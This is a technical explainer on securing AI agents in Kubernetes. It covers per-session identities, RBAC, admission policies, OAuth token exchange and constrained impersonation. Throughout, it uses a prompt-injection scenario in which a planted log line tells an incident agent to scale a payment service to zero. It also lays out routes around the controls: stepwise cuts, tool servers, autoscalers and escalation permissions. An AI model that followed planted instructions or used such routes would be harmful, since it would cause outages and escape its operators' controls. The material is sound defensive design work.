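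*Agyn*, by Benkovich and Valkov (2026), describes a platform that gives each session its own identity. Each conversation with an agent gets its own pod, for one user and one task. A central orchestrator requests an X.509 identity when the pod starts and deletes it when the pod stops, which by default happens after five minutes without activity. Benkovich and Valkov work for the company that makes the platform. They don't report how long it takes to issue an identity.

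That delay matters because *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) argues that X.509 certificates take too long to issue for short-lived agents, and that SPIRE needs too much infrastructure. *AIP* gives no measurements of the delay either. Agyn uses a different certificate system from SPIRE, but it suggests that issuing a certificate per session is at least workable when sessions last minutes.

Prakash's own protocol is designed to support a separate identity for each task. A parent agent can create a sub-agent whose name is its public key, so no server has to register it. In a test with several agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. Checking credentials evidently takes far less time than running a language model. Deciding who should create the identities is harder. If the checkout agent creates its own, an attacker who controls it can create them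 too, which would make a log of task names unreliable. In Agyn, the orchestrator creates the identities outside the agent's pod.

For the checkout agent, Kubernetes can provide most of the benefits of session identities without a new system. A team can use one ServiceAccount for the agent and start a new pod for each incident. When the API server verifies a token, it adds the pod's name and unique ID to the authenticated identity, so the audit log can distinguish two incidents handled on the same day. Deleting a pod ends only that session. The extra load is small. The Kubernetes project estimates one token request per pod about every 48 minutes, so a thousand agent pods would generate about 21 requests a minute. However, every session would have the same permissions, because Kubernetes permissions apply to the ServiceAccount.

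### Identity across organisations

In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) objects that SPIFFE and SPIRE depend on control of the infrastructure. SPIRE can verify the checkout agent's image because the same company runs the node. If the agent contacts a supplier's service, the supplier can't inspect the node, so it can't confirm for itself that the agent matches its certificate.

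One answer is federation, in which organisations agree to accept each other's issuers. Two SPIFFE trust domains can exchange public keys, and South also points to OpenID Federation, a standard for establishing trust between separate identity systems. Cloud providers already accept identities from clusters that their customers configure, so the technical part works. The supplier still has to trust the company to check its workloads properly. That may be acceptable between firms with a contract, but it is much less acceptable when an agent contacts services its operator has never dealt with.

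Self-certified identities, such as those in Prakash's protocol, don't need an agreement between issuers. But they only prove that the sender holds the private key matching a public key, so the supplier needs other evidence of who operates the agent and why it should have access.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a working group on workload identity called WIMSE. Several people have submitted drafts on agents, including AIMS, which treats an agent as a workload and combines SPIFFE, WIMSE and the authorisation standard OAuth. AIMS also addresses the problem of the gateway that hides the original caller by having the agent sign each request separately, including its destination and time. A service further along can then verify which agent sent the request, and an intermediary can't reuse the signature for a different one.

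AIMS is an individual submission to the IETF, and IETF drafts can change or expire. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April 2026, its security considerations section was only a placeholder. Prakash lists other drafts that link an agent's identity to its owner's, add information about agents to JWTs, or manage the creation and removal of agents' accounts. Teams can already use SPIFFE and ServiceAccount tokens, but it is too early to build on the assumption that one of these drafts will become the standard for agents.

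### A valid identity and a hijacked agent

The planted log line poses a more basic problem because the checkout agent still runs in the same pod, from the same image and under the same ServiceAccount after reading it. Its token remains valid, and SPIRE would issue it the same certificate. Otsuka and colleagues argue that current methods authenticate the container but not the model, the system prompt or the intention behind the next tool call.

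An agent's identity could also include details of its model. South suggests adding the model, its version and its provider to the agent's credential, so that a service could refuse an agent whose operator has switched to an untested model. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal that goes further by including a hash of the model's parameters, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. A company that uses a hosted model can't compute this hash because it has no access to the parameters. It can still detect changes to the agent's standing instructions if it stores them in the container image, because changing them then changes the image's digest.

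None of these additions would detect the attack on checkout, because prompt injection changes only the text in the agent's context. That text also changes at every step of normal work, so a fixed hash of it would be useless. Otsuka and colleagues consider verifying an agent's intent an open research problem.

Ordinary software has a similar weakness, since a web server keeps its credentials when an attacker exploits a bug in it. Operators still give each web server its own identity, which limits what the attacker gains and shows which server made a request. The checkout agent's identity has the same benefits, and it lets the API server apply rules to that agent alone.

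## What can Kubernetes permissions and admission rules forbid?

Role-based access control (RBAC), which works at the authorisation stage, and admission policies limit what the checkout agent can do with its identity. RBAC can, for example, deny the agent access to stored passwords, but an admission policy is needed to let the agent scale checkout while preventing it from reducing the number of copies to zero.

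### Roles and bindings

Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* describes four types of RBAC object. A Role lists permissions within one namespace. A ClusterRole belongs to no namespace, so it can also cover objects that have no namespace, such as nodes. Neither has any effect until a binding grants it to a user, group or ServiceAccount. A RoleBinding grants permissions only in its own namespace, even if it refers to a ClusterRole, while a ClusterRoleBinding grants them across the cluster.

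The Role below gives the checkout agent read access for its investigations, and the binding grants the Role to the agent's ServiceAccount.

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  namespace: prod-payments
  name: incident-reader
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods", "pods/log", "events"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
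  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
---
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: RoleBinding
metadata:
  namespace: prod-payments
  name: incident-agent-reads
subjects:
- kind: ServiceAccount
  name: incident-agent
  namespace: agents
roleRef:
  apiGroup: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
  kind: Role
  name: incident-reader
```

The agent runs in the `agents` namespace, but its permissions apply in `prod-payments` because the binding is there. `pods/log` is a subresource, a part of an object that requires separate permission. Without that entry, the agent could list checkout's pods but not read their logs.

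RBAC has no deny rules. The agent has every permission that any binding grants to its ServiceAccount or to a group the ServiceAccount belongs to. Every ServiceAccount belongs to a group for its namespace and another for all ServiceAccounts in the cluster. If an administrator has given the cluster-wide group permission to read Secrets, the checkout agent has that permission too, and nothing in `incident-reader` can remove it. Anyone reviewing the agent's access therefore has to check the bindings to its groups too. By default, a new ServiceAccount outside the kube-system namespace can read only basic information about the API.

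Naming each object type in an agent's Role takes longer than using a wildcard or the built-in `view` role, but the agent's access then can't grow unless someone edits its Role. The `view` role covers most types of object in a namespace, and administrators can extend it to new types. A wildcard automatically covers types that don't exist yet.

The agent also needs to scale and restart checkout. Scaling has its own subresource, so a narrow rule is possible:

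```yaml
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments/scale"]
  resourceNames: ["checkout"]
  verbs: ["get", "update", "patch"]
```

This rule lets the agent change the number of copies of checkout, but not its image or ServiceAccount, or the size of any other Deployment. RBAC can't restrict the number itself. Restarts are harder to isolate because they have no subresource, so the agent needs permission to patch the whole Deployment, including its pod template.

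### Permissions that lead to wider access

Some permissions let their holder gain others. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* lists many such permissions, and the table covers those most relevant to an operations agent.

| Permission | What an attacker could gain from it |
|---|---|
| Read Secrets | Passwords and keys in the namespace, possibly including credentials for other ServiceAccounts |
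| Create pods, Deployments or Jobs | A program of the attacker's choice, running as any ServiceAccount in the namespace with any of its Secrets attached |
| Run commands in a pod (`pods/exec`) | The pod's token, files and network access |
| Create tokens (`serviceaccounts/token`) | Valid tokens for other ServiceAccounts |
| Edit Roles and bindings | Any permission, if the attacker also has the special verbs `escalate` or `bind` |
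| Edit a namespace's labels | Weaker security settings for pods, or network access that depends on a label |

Denying an agent `get` on Secrets does little to protect them if the agent still has `list`. It can't request a Secret by name, but the response to a list request includes the contents of every Secret. The `view` role excludes Secrets for this reason.

An agent given the built-in `edit` role to make repairs can't change Roles, but it can read Secrets and run pods as any ServiceAccount in the namespace. Kubernetes' guidance is to treat boundaries within a namespace as weak. If prod-payments also contains a deployment tool with broad permissions, an agent that can create pods there can use those permissions too. Moving the tool to another namespace would prevent this.

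The API server protects Roles and bindings better. A requester needs the `escalate` verb to create a Role that contains permissions it lacks, and the `bind` verb to bind such a Role to anyone. An attacker who controls an agent with ordinary permission to create bindings could still give the agent's own permissions to another account, which would keep them after the operators shut the agent down.

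Podala Narasimha recommends giving agents read-only Roles by default and no access to `pods/exec`, Secrets, token creation or RBAC objects. This advice doesn't cover permission to create or edit workloads, which can be just as powerful. Podala Narasimha also recommends the "restricted" Pod Security Standard for namespaces that host agents. The standard blocks privileged pods, which could take over a node, but doesn't limit which ServiceAccount a pod uses.

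Even a narrow grant depends on Kubernetes' own software to enforce its limits. In September 2026 the project disclosed a flaw in the controller for StatefulSets, which manage programs that store data. According to Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending September 27, 2026*, a user who could write StatefulSets and their revision records in one namespace could make the controller create a pod in another. The controller was a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's example. The project rated the flaw medium severity and fixed it in version 1.37.1 and in patches for three older versions.

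### The nodes/proxy permission

The kubelet on each node has its own API, separate from the API server. Monitoring tools use it to list the node's pods or check the node's health. Until recently, both tasks required a permission called `nodes/proxy`, which also allows its holder to run commands in any container on the node.

Kubernetes' guidance warns that the `get` verb on `nodes/proxy` is enough to run commands, and that access through `nodes/proxy` bypasses audit logging and admission control. Administrators often granted monitoring tools only this permission, which sounds read-only.

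Kubernetes' *KEP-2862* (2024) introduced separate permissions for several read-only tasks.

| Task | Permission before | Narrowest permission now |
|---|---|---|
| List the node's pods | `nodes/proxy` | `nodes/pods` |
| Check the kubelet's health | `nodes/proxy` | `nodes/healthz` |
| Read the kubelet's configuration | `nodes/proxy` | `nodes/configz` |
| Read metrics | `nodes/metrics` | `nodes/metrics` |
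| Run commands in containers | `nodes/proxy` | `nodes/proxy` |

The designers kept the various ways of running commands under one permission. Splitting them would not have made a grant safer, because an attacker who has one gains little from the others.

When a tool requests the list of pods, the kubelet now checks whether the tool has the `nodes/pods` permission. If it doesn't, the kubelet checks for `nodes/proxy`. This second check keeps older tools working after an upgrade, but the upgrade alone doesn't reduce anyone's access. To do that, an administrator has to replace each old `nodes/proxy` grant. According to the Kubernetes announcement, dozens of widely used Helm charts (packages for installing software in a cluster) grant `nodes/proxy` by default.

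The new permissions became stable in version 1.36, and administrators can no longer turn them off. Kubernetes released the current version, 1.37, on 26 August 2026. Its latest patch is 1.37.3, according to Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending November 22, 2026*. Linuxiac's *Kubernetes 1.38 Set to Improve Resource Management and Pod Evictions* (2026) previews the next version, which is due in December.

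A Role in prod-payments can't grant the checkout agent access to `nodes/proxy`, because nodes don't belong to namespaces. But the tool that supplies the agent's metrics might have that access. An attacker who took over that tool could then run commands inside checkout's containers without leaving an entry in the API server's audit log.

### A rule against scaling to zero

A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy contains checks written in CEL (Common Expression Language), a small language for true-or-false conditions. The API server runs these checks itself before it stores a change. The policy below is adapted from one by Podala Narasimha.

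```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: agents-keep-services-running
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["apps"]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["UPDATE"]
      resources: ["deployments", "deployments/scale"]
  matchConditions:
  - name: only-agents
    expression: "request.userInfo.username.startsWith('system:serviceaccount:agents:')"
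  validations:
  - expression: "has(object.spec.replicas) && object.spec.replicas > 0"
    message: "an agent must leave at least one copy running"
```

If the agent follows the planted log line and asks to scale checkout to zero, RBAC allows the request because the agent has permission to scale checkout. The request fits `matchConstraints` because it updates a Deployment's scale, and it meets the match condition because the agent's username starts with the required prefix. The API server then evaluates the validation, which requires `object`, the new version of the record, to have more than zero copies. The request sets the number to zero, so the server rejects the change and returns the message.

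The policy takes effect only after an administrator creates a separate binding for it. The binding determines whether a failed check blocks the request, is recorded in the audit log, or both. A team can start by only logging failed checks to see which legitimate repairs the rule would have blocked. The line `failurePolicy: Fail` makes the API server reject the request if an expression produces an error.

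Podala Narasimha's original rule accepts a request that contains no replica count. This is harmless for a full Deployment, because Kubernetes sets a missing count to one. But in the smaller record that the scale subresource uses, the count is an optional number, and Kubernetes normally omits such numbers when they are zero. The original rule might therefore accept the request it is meant to block, so the version above requires the count to be present. A team that uses either version should test it by sending a real request to scale a test service to zero.

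A similar rule can make restarts safer. A restart normally changes only a note in the Deployment's template, so a second policy, for Deployments but not their scale subresource, could require everything about the containers to stay the same:

```
object.spec.template.spec == oldObject.spec.template.spec
```

`oldObject` is the object before the change. The agent could still restart checkout but could not switch it to an attacker's image or another ServiceAccount. Clusters with admission webhooks that add containers to a pod based on annotations in its template would also need to restrict those annotations.

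### Cuts that stop above zero

A cut from 40 copies to one satisfies the rule, because one is more than zero. If checkout needs 30 copies to serve its customers, most payments would probably still fail. To catch this, the rule has to compare the old and new counts. For example, the following expression rejects any request that removes more than half of the copies:

```
object.spec.replicas * 2 >= oldObject.spec.replicas
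```

An attacker could get around a limit on the size of each cut by making several smaller ones. Six requests could take checkout from 40 copies to 20, 10, 5, 3, 2 and then 1. Each would pass because the API server evaluates every request separately and doesn't count how many the agent has made.

An example policy in Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* reads the maximum number of replicas from a separate object, so each team can set its own limit. A policy can read a minimum the same way, but a fixed minimum is stronger than one each team can set.

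| Request | More than zero | At most half removed | At least 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 0 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| 40 to 1 | Allowed | Rejected | Rejected |
| 40 to 20 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 40 to 1 in six steps | Allowed | Allowed | Rejected at the second step |

Someone has to choose the minimum and update it as traffic changes. The agent must not be able to edit the object that holds the minimum, or an attacker could use the agent to lower it before scaling checkout down. A minimum also doesn't prevent repeated restarts. Limiting those requires a component that records earlier requests, such as a gateway.

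### Reads never reach admission

Admission policies can't stop an agent from reading a Secret, because the API server doesn't apply them to reads. *SIG Auth* (Láznička and Käldström, 2026) describes admission as a stage that can only take permissions away, and only for requests that pass through it. Limits on reads therefore have to come from authorisation.

RBAC can restrict access by object type, namespace and name, but not by content. It can let the agent read the logs of pods in prod-payments, but it can't filter out lines that contain a customer's details or the planted instruction. The read-only Role in this section would protect checkout from changes, but it would still expose the agent to the attack and give it data that an attacker might want.

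*KEP-4601* (2024), stable since Kubernetes 1.34, allows an authorisation module to restrict list requests by label. For example, the module can let a program list the pods with a particular label but refuse a request to list every pod. RBAC doesn't support this, so the cluster needs an external authorisation service.

Requests to run a command in a pod through the API server go through admission, even though they change no stored object. An admission policy could therefore block these requests from agents, but it is simpler not to grant agents access to `pods/exec`.

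### Changes made under another identity

The match condition in the policy refers to the account that sends the request, which need not be the agent's.

| How the agent reduces checkout's copies | Account that makes the change | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| It calls the API server directly | The agent's | Yes |
| It asks a tool server to scale checkout | The tool server's | No |
| It changes the settings of checkout's autoscaler | The autoscaler's controller | No |
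| It edits a configuration file in a Git repository | The program that applies the repository's contents | No |

According to Red Hat's *Chapter 6. ValidatingAdmissionPolicy*, the API server skips a policy if any of its match conditions is false. In the last three rows, the server would store a count of zero without evaluating the validation.

The second row describes Podala Narasimha's own reference architecture. Its agents have no access to the Kubernetes API. Tool servers in a separate namespace make all changes, each under its own ServiceAccount. The description calls for admission policies that match both agents and tool servers, but the policy as printed matches only ServiceAccounts in the `agents` namespace. It therefore restricts accounts that already have no access and does not cover the tool server account that scales checkout.

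This weakens one of the design's main claims. In the walkthrough of the planted log line, Podala Narasimha relies on the printed policy to block the change if the gateway in front of the tool server is misconfigured. But the API server would skip the policy, so a gateway error that let the request through could take checkout offline.

The simplest fix is to add the tool server's ServiceAccount to the match condition. If engineers use the same tool server, the rule would also restrict them, so agents may need their own tool server. The match would still fail if the tool server used impersonation to send the request as a human user.

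The third row doesn't require a tool server. An autoscaler adjusts the number of copies of a service to match demand, within a range set in its record. An agent that can edit the record could set the maximum to one, and the controller would then reduce the service to one copy. Network World's *Kubernetes 1.37 advances workload-aware scheduling and cluster networking* (2026) reports that version 1.37 also lets autoscalers reduce a service to zero copies by default, if they use metrics from outside its pods.

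A policy can protect the service without listing every agent and tool server if it applies to requests from any sender. It could reject any change that takes a Deployment in prod-payments below its minimum, with an exception for a small group of engineers who do maintenance. If someone forgot to add an exception, the policy would block legitimate work and somebody would soon notice, whereas an agent or tool server missing from a match condition might go unnoticed until an attack. The policy would also cover changes made through Git, though these are a smaller concern if a person reviews each one.

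### Built-in rules and separate policy engines

Before Kubernetes had ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, teams usually wrote such rules for a separate policy engine. The best-known open-source engines are Kyverno and OPA Gatekeeper. They typically run as admission webhooks, so the API server sends each relevant request to the engine over the network and waits for a response.

*KEP-3488*, the design for the built-in rules, is meant to cover the vast majority of validation without a webhook, but not to replace webhooks altogether. Policy engines can do things the built-in rules can't, such as verify the signature on a container image or scan objects already in the cluster. They also come with larger libraries of ready-made policies.

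For the checkout rule, the built-in option is better because it has fewer ways to fail. If a webhook stops responding, the API server must either reject every change the webhook would have checked or let them all through. This could easily happen during an investigation, because the incident agent works when parts of the cluster are already failing. A webhook is also another service to attack. Sessionize's *Authorized?*, an abstract for a Kubernetes security talk, says any program on the cluster's service network can contact an admission webhook without authenticating. It cites IngressNightmare, a 2025 vulnerability that relied on this exposure.

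Teams can use both the built-in policies and a policy engine. According to Podala Narasimha, Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's managed Kubernetes services all support the built-in policies. Microsoft also offers a policy service based on Gatekeeper, and Google has its own Policy Controller, while Amazon's customers install an engine themselves. Kyverno also supports policies written in CEL, and its *mutatingpolicy v1* schema provides the same `object` and `oldObject` variables as the built-in policies, so a team can reuse much of a rule if it later needs an engine.

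With either approach, the agent must not be able to edit the policies. The API server has no equivalent of the `escalate` check for these policies. Anyone who can create a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy and its binding can block every write in the cluster, and anyone who can delete one can remove a limit on the agent. Cloud Native Now's *Kubernetes v1.37 Enhances Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2026) describes a beta feature in version 1.37 that loads policies from files when the API server starts, so that someone with administrative permissions in the cluster can't bypass them.

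### Conditional authorisation

To let the agent scale checkout to some replica counts but not others, an administrator currently has to grant a broader permission than intended in RBAC and then restrict it at admission. *KEP-5681* (Käldström, 2025) lists several problems with this approach. If the grant takes effect before the admission policy, or outlasts it, the agent has the full permission for a while. The administrator has to specify the agent's identity in both places, and the two entries may not match. A user who checks the permission with `kubectl auth can-i` gets a yes with no mention of the limit.

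SIG Auth, the Kubernetes group responsible for authentication and authorisation, is developing an alternative called conditional authorisation. An authorisation module could give the answer "allow if", together with a condition on the content of the change. In simplified form, a policy for the checkout agent might be:

```
user == "system:serviceaccount:agents:incident-agent"
&& namespace == "prod-payments"
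&& resource == "deployments/scale"
&& object.spec.replicas >= 20
```

When the agent tries to scale checkout to one copy, the authorisation module has the data to evaluate the first three lines, but not the new number of copies. It evaluates those lines as true and leaves `object.spec.replicas >= 20` as a condition, a technique called partial evaluation. The API server keeps this condition with the request and evaluates it during admission, when the new count is available. One is less than 20, so the server refuses the request.

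If a different account makes the request, the first line is false, so the number of copies doesn't matter. Unless another rule grants the permission, the server can refuse the request without processing its content.

This design would prevent the error in Podala Narasimha's rule, because a conditional grant that doesn't match the tool server gives it no permission, whereas an admission policy that doesn't match leaves its existing permission unrestricted. An administrator could still give the tool server a separate unconditional grant, but that would be a visible decision rather than a side effect of a username prefix.

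Conditional authorisation will initially cover the same requests as admission, so it won't limit what an agent reads. It also doesn't add conditions to RBAC, so a team would have to run an external authorisation service to return them. Kubernetes' *Webhook Mode* documentation shows how such a service would do this. Most permissions don't need conditions. In Speaker Deck slides about an early prototype, the presenter suggested that RBAC is probably the best option for 90% of use cases.

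SIG Auth first planned an alpha release for version 1.36, but a later copy of Käldström's proposal moves it to 1.37. The Kubernetes documentation prepared for that version lists the feature as alpha and disabled by default. Production clusters will therefore need separate grants and admission policies for some time. Administrators should make sure the policy is active before creating the grant.

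## Whose authority should an agent use when it acts for a person?

The checkout agent sometimes acts at a person's request. Suppose Jo, a junior engineer, is allowed to read checkout's logs but not to restart the service. If she asks the agent to restart it, whether the restart is allowed depends on whose permissions the agent uses.

### Three designs

An agent that uses its own authority sends every request under its ServiceAccount. If Jo, a junior engineer, asks it to restart checkout, the API server allows the restart because the agent has permission, and has no record that Jo asked. This makes the agent a confused deputy even if no one has planted malicious text for it to read. Its instructions could tell it to refuse junior engineers, but Jo would only need to persuade the model to make an exception.

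An agent can instead act with the user's full authority by passing on the user's token. Jo's restart now fails, as it should. But suppose Priya, a senior engineer who can also read Secrets, asks the agent to investigate some errors. The agent can now read Secrets too, and so can an attacker who hijacks it. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) calls this design impersonation and adds that it damages the audit trail, because the log shows only the user.

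The third design gives the agent only what the user, the agent and the task all permit. If *U*, *A* and *T* are the sets of actions that each permits, the agent's effective permissions are their intersection:

*U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

Jo's set *U* contains only reading logs. Priya's set *U* contains reading logs, restarting and scaling checkout, and reading Secrets. The agent's set *A* contains reading logs and restarting and scaling checkout. The task is to investigate errors and restart checkout if necessary, so *T* contains reading logs and restarting checkout.

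| Who asks | Agent's own authority | User's whole authority | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jo | Read logs, restart, scale | Read logs | Read logs |
| Priya | Read logs, restart, scale | Read logs, restart, scale, read Secrets | Read logs, restart |

In Priya's session, the intersection blocks the planted instruction to scale checkout to zero only because of *T*, since both she and the agent have permission to scale the service. Red Hat's version of the formula omits *T* and intersects only the user's permissions with the agent's. That would stop Jo from gaining permission to restart, but it would allow the planted instruction when Priya is the user.

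The task's permissions are also the hardest of the three to define. Something other than the model has to set them before the agent reads any logs, or the attacker can influence them. A team could offer a few fixed task types, such as "investigate" and "restart", each with a list of permissions that an engineer wrote. Free-text requests are harder because some component has to translate them into permissions. If the task involves scaling, the agent needs permission to scale, so the admission policy still has to enforce the minimum replica count.

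The intersection applies to new requests, not to what the agent already has in memory. If the agent keeps notes from Priya's sessions and uses them in Jo's, Jo could learn things she isn't allowed to read. The agent therefore needs to keep separate notes for each user or keep no notes at all.

### Exchanging a user's token

To apply the intersection, a service has to know both who asked and which agent is acting. The OAuth standard has a procedure for putting both into one token. Jones (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, defines how a program sends existing tokens to an authorisation server and receives a new one. For Jo's request, the main fields would be:

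| Field | Meaning | Value for Jo's request |
|---|---|---|
| `subject_token` | Proves who the request is for | Jo's login token |
| `actor_token` | Proves who will act | The agent's token |
| `audience` | The service that should accept the new token | The checkout tool server |
| `scope` | The actions the new token should allow | Read logs |

The authorisation server verifies both tokens and checks its policy on who may act for whom. Jo's token can help here, because an optional claim called `may_act` names a party that is allowed to act for her. If the server agrees, it issues a token with claims like these:

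```json
{
  "iss": "address of the authorisation server",
  "aud": "checkout-tools",
  "scope": "logs:read",
  "sub": "jo@example.com",
  "act": {"sub": "system:serviceaccount:agents:incident-agent"}
}
```

In delegation, the token's subject, `sub`, is still Jo, and the actor claim, `act`, identifies the agent. If the program leaves out the actor token, the server can only issue a token that names Jo alone, and the service that receives it can't distinguish the agent from her.

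The exchange doesn't cancel Jo's original token, so an agent that has seen the original can keep using it. The exchange should therefore happen outside the agent's process. The server should also authenticate the program that requests the exchange, because otherwise anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

A token request can list several audiences and scopes, but the new token then carries every scope at every audience. If the agent needs to read from a metrics service and perform a restart through the checkout tool server, two separate tokens are safer, because a single token would let it attempt both actions at both services.

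### The exchange in Kagenti

Red Hat built a working version with Kagenti, an open-source project for orchestrating agents. It uses the document summarisers described earlier, summarizer-hr and summarizer-tech. A user called Alice asks summarizer-tech to summarise a document, and the request goes through these steps:

1. Alice logs in through Keycloak, an identity server, and receives a token in her name.
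2. She chooses summarizer-tech, and her browser's request travels to the service that fronts the agents.
3. A proxy called AuthBridge intercepts the request before it arrives and sends Alice's token to Keycloak.
4. Keycloak returns a new token that names both Alice and summarizer-tech.
5. The agent service forwards the new token to the document service.
6. The document service verifies Keycloak's signature and extracts both names.

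The agents don't carry tokens, so an attacker who hijacks the summariser has no token to copy. They also contain none of the security logic, so a team can swap in a different agent without rewriting that logic.

Red Hat, however, reverses the standard's use of the `sub` and `act` claims. In its token `sub` is summarizer-tech and `act` is Alice, so a service that follows the standard would treat Alice as acting for the summariser. This does no harm while Red Hat controls every service that reads the tokens, but it could cause errors once an outside service reads them.

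### Which component computes the intersection

Naming both the user and the agent in a token doesn't reduce either one's permissions. If the document service checked only the user's name, the agent would have all of that user's access to documents, and the `act` claim would only help the log show which agent acted. Some component has to look up the permissions of both the user and the agent and compare them.

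In Red Hat's demonstration, that component is Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general-purpose policy engine. The document service sends OPA the user's and agent's names, and OPA looks up the departments for each. Bob, a user, belongs to finance and admin, while the agent summarizer-tech covers finance and engineering, so the intersection is finance. Bob can open three of the five documents himself, including one that is public, but only two through the agent. A new agent has no access until someone adds it to the policy.

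The authorisation server could do the calculation instead, and issue a token whose scope contains only the permitted actions. Services then have less to do, but the scope can go out of date. If Jo moves to another team, her token keeps its old scope until it expires. A policy engine that runs on each request uses current data, but it adds another call and another service that must stay up.

Neither approach works directly with a service that can't interpret these tokens. Red Hat's *The last mile* (2026) describes a gateway that converts the result into credentials for outside services. For Amazon S3 storage, the gateway queries OPA for the intersection, writes it into an AWS session policy, and obtains credentials that last 15 minutes. AWS allows a request only if both the gateway's own role and the session policy allow it. When Carol, who belongs only to HR, uses summarizer-tech, the intersection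 is empty and the gateway issues no credentials.

Red Hat recommends using the target system's own enforcement wherever possible, and describes AWS as the backstop if Red Hat's code has a bug. AWS is only a partial backstop, because the gateway writes the session policy. If the gateway calculates an intersection of permissions that is too wide, AWS will allow the excess access, up to the limits of the gateway's role. Red Hat has built only the S3 version, but proposes similar converters for GitHub, databases and SSH. Slack has no suitably narrow credentials, so the gateway would have to filter each call.

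### Impersonation in Kubernetes

The Kubernetes API server lets one account act as another. According to Kubernetes' *User Impersonation*, a program authenticates as itself and names the user to impersonate in an `Impersonate-User` header. The API server checks that the program may impersonate that user, then replaces the program's identity with the user's and authorises the request as if the user had sent it.

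This would let a tool server handle Jo's request correctly. When the tool server impersonates Jo, the API server refuses the request because RBAC does not allow Jo to restart checkout. The audit log records both Jo's account and the tool server's.

The older form of impersonation uses a single RBAC verb, `impersonate`. An administrator can limit whom a program may impersonate but not what it may do as that person. If the tool server may impersonate Priya, it has her whole authority in every namespace, including any permission to read Secrets or delete services, and the grant is permanent. In the documentation's example, a user called clark, who isn't allowed to look up a node, impersonates a member of an administrators' group and empties the node of its pods.

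### Constrained impersonation

Kubernetes' *KEP-5284* (2025) addresses this by splitting the grant into two permissions, one for whom a program may impersonate and one for what it may do while impersonating. The feature, called constrained impersonation, was alpha in version 1.35 and became beta, on by default, in 1.36. The Kubernetes project plans to make it stable in 1.38, but first at least one program that acts for users, as the checkout tool server does, must adopt it successfully.

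The rules below are for a tool server that acts for Jo and Priya.

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: ClusterRole
metadata:
  name: act-as-payments-engineers
rules:
- apiGroups: ["authentication.k8s.io"]
  resources: ["users"]
  resourceNames: ["jo@example.com", "priya@example.com"]
  verbs: ["impersonate:user-info"]
---
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
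  namespace: prod-payments
  name: restart-for-engineers
rules:
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
  verbs: ["impersonate-on:user-info:get", "impersonate-on:user-info:patch"]
```

An administrator attaches the first rule to the tool server's ServiceAccount with a ClusterRoleBinding and the second with a RoleBinding in prod-payments. When the tool server tries to restart checkout for Jo, the API server finds that the tool server may impersonate her and may patch Deployments while doing so. It then checks whether Jo herself may patch the Deployment, and rejects the request because she may not. The same request for Priya succeeds. If the tool server tries to read a Secret as Priya, the request fails even though she has that permission, because the second rule doesn't cover Secrets.

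The agent can take only the actions that are listed in the second rule and that the user is permitted to take. To limit access by task as well, a team can run two tool servers, one with rules for investigating and one with rules for restarting, and connect each session to the one it needs.

The designers considered a simpler check that required both the program and the user to have the ordinary permission. They rejected it because it would give the program permissions it shouldn't have. For example, a tool server with ordinary permission to restart checkout could do so when nobody had asked. Under constrained impersonation, the tool server can't restart anything as itself.

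The tool server can still choose which user to impersonate. The API server doesn't check that Priya asked for anything when her name appears in the header. The tool server should therefore take the name from a verified token, such as one from a token exchange, and never from an argument that the model supplies. The same applies to groups. If Priya's permissions come from a group, the tool server has to send the group's name in another header. The API server checks that the tool server may impersonate the group, but not that the user belongs to it, so a faulty tool server could combine Jo's name with Priya's group.

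The rules can't pair particular users with particular actions, either. An administrator can't let the tool server read pods for Jo but restart Deployments only for Priya, because all the actions in the second rule are allowed for every user in the first. The administrator has to make that distinction in the users' own permissions.

If the new checks fail, the API server looks for the older `impersonate` permission and accepts the request if it finds one. This keeps existing programs working, but it also means the new checks don't constrain a tool server that has both kinds of grant. Administrators have to remove the old grant, much as they do with `nodes/proxy`.

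Admission policies also check the impersonated user's identity instead of the tool server's, so a rule that matches only agents' usernames would not apply to Priya's session.

### When one agent calls another

Suppose the checkout agent asks a database agent to investigate a possible database slowdown. If the checkout agent authenticates only as itself, the database agent can't tell that Jo started the work. It might then return customer records that the checkout agent is allowed to see but Jo is not.

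Red Hat's answer is to keep every party in the token and intersect all their permissions. When Alice's summariser asks an agent called reviewer-ops for a second opinion, the calculation is:

{engineering, finance} ∩ {finance, engineering} ∩ {engineering, admin} = {engineering}

Each additional agent can only reduce the access, which protects the data but can also block useful work. A coordinating agent usually needs few permissions of its own, so a specialist it calls would inherit almost none. The team would have to give the coordinator database access it never uses directly, the same problem that made the Kubernetes designers reject a plain intersection. A possible compromise is to intersect the user's permissions with those of the agent that does the work, and separately limit which agents may call it.

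The token exchange standard is closer to this compromise. A token can list earlier agents by nesting one `act` claim inside another, but Jones specifies that services must base access decisions only on the top-level claims and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. The user is the subject of a standard token, so the user always counts in access decisions. Red Hat puts the latest agent at the top instead, so once there are two agents, Alice is in the innermost claim and a service that follows the standard would have to ignore her.

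The nested list is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the authorisation server signs the finished token but the earlier agents don't sign their own steps. A service therefore has to trust that the server checked the sequence properly, and the standard gives no detailed rules for that check.

### The case against ordinary tokens

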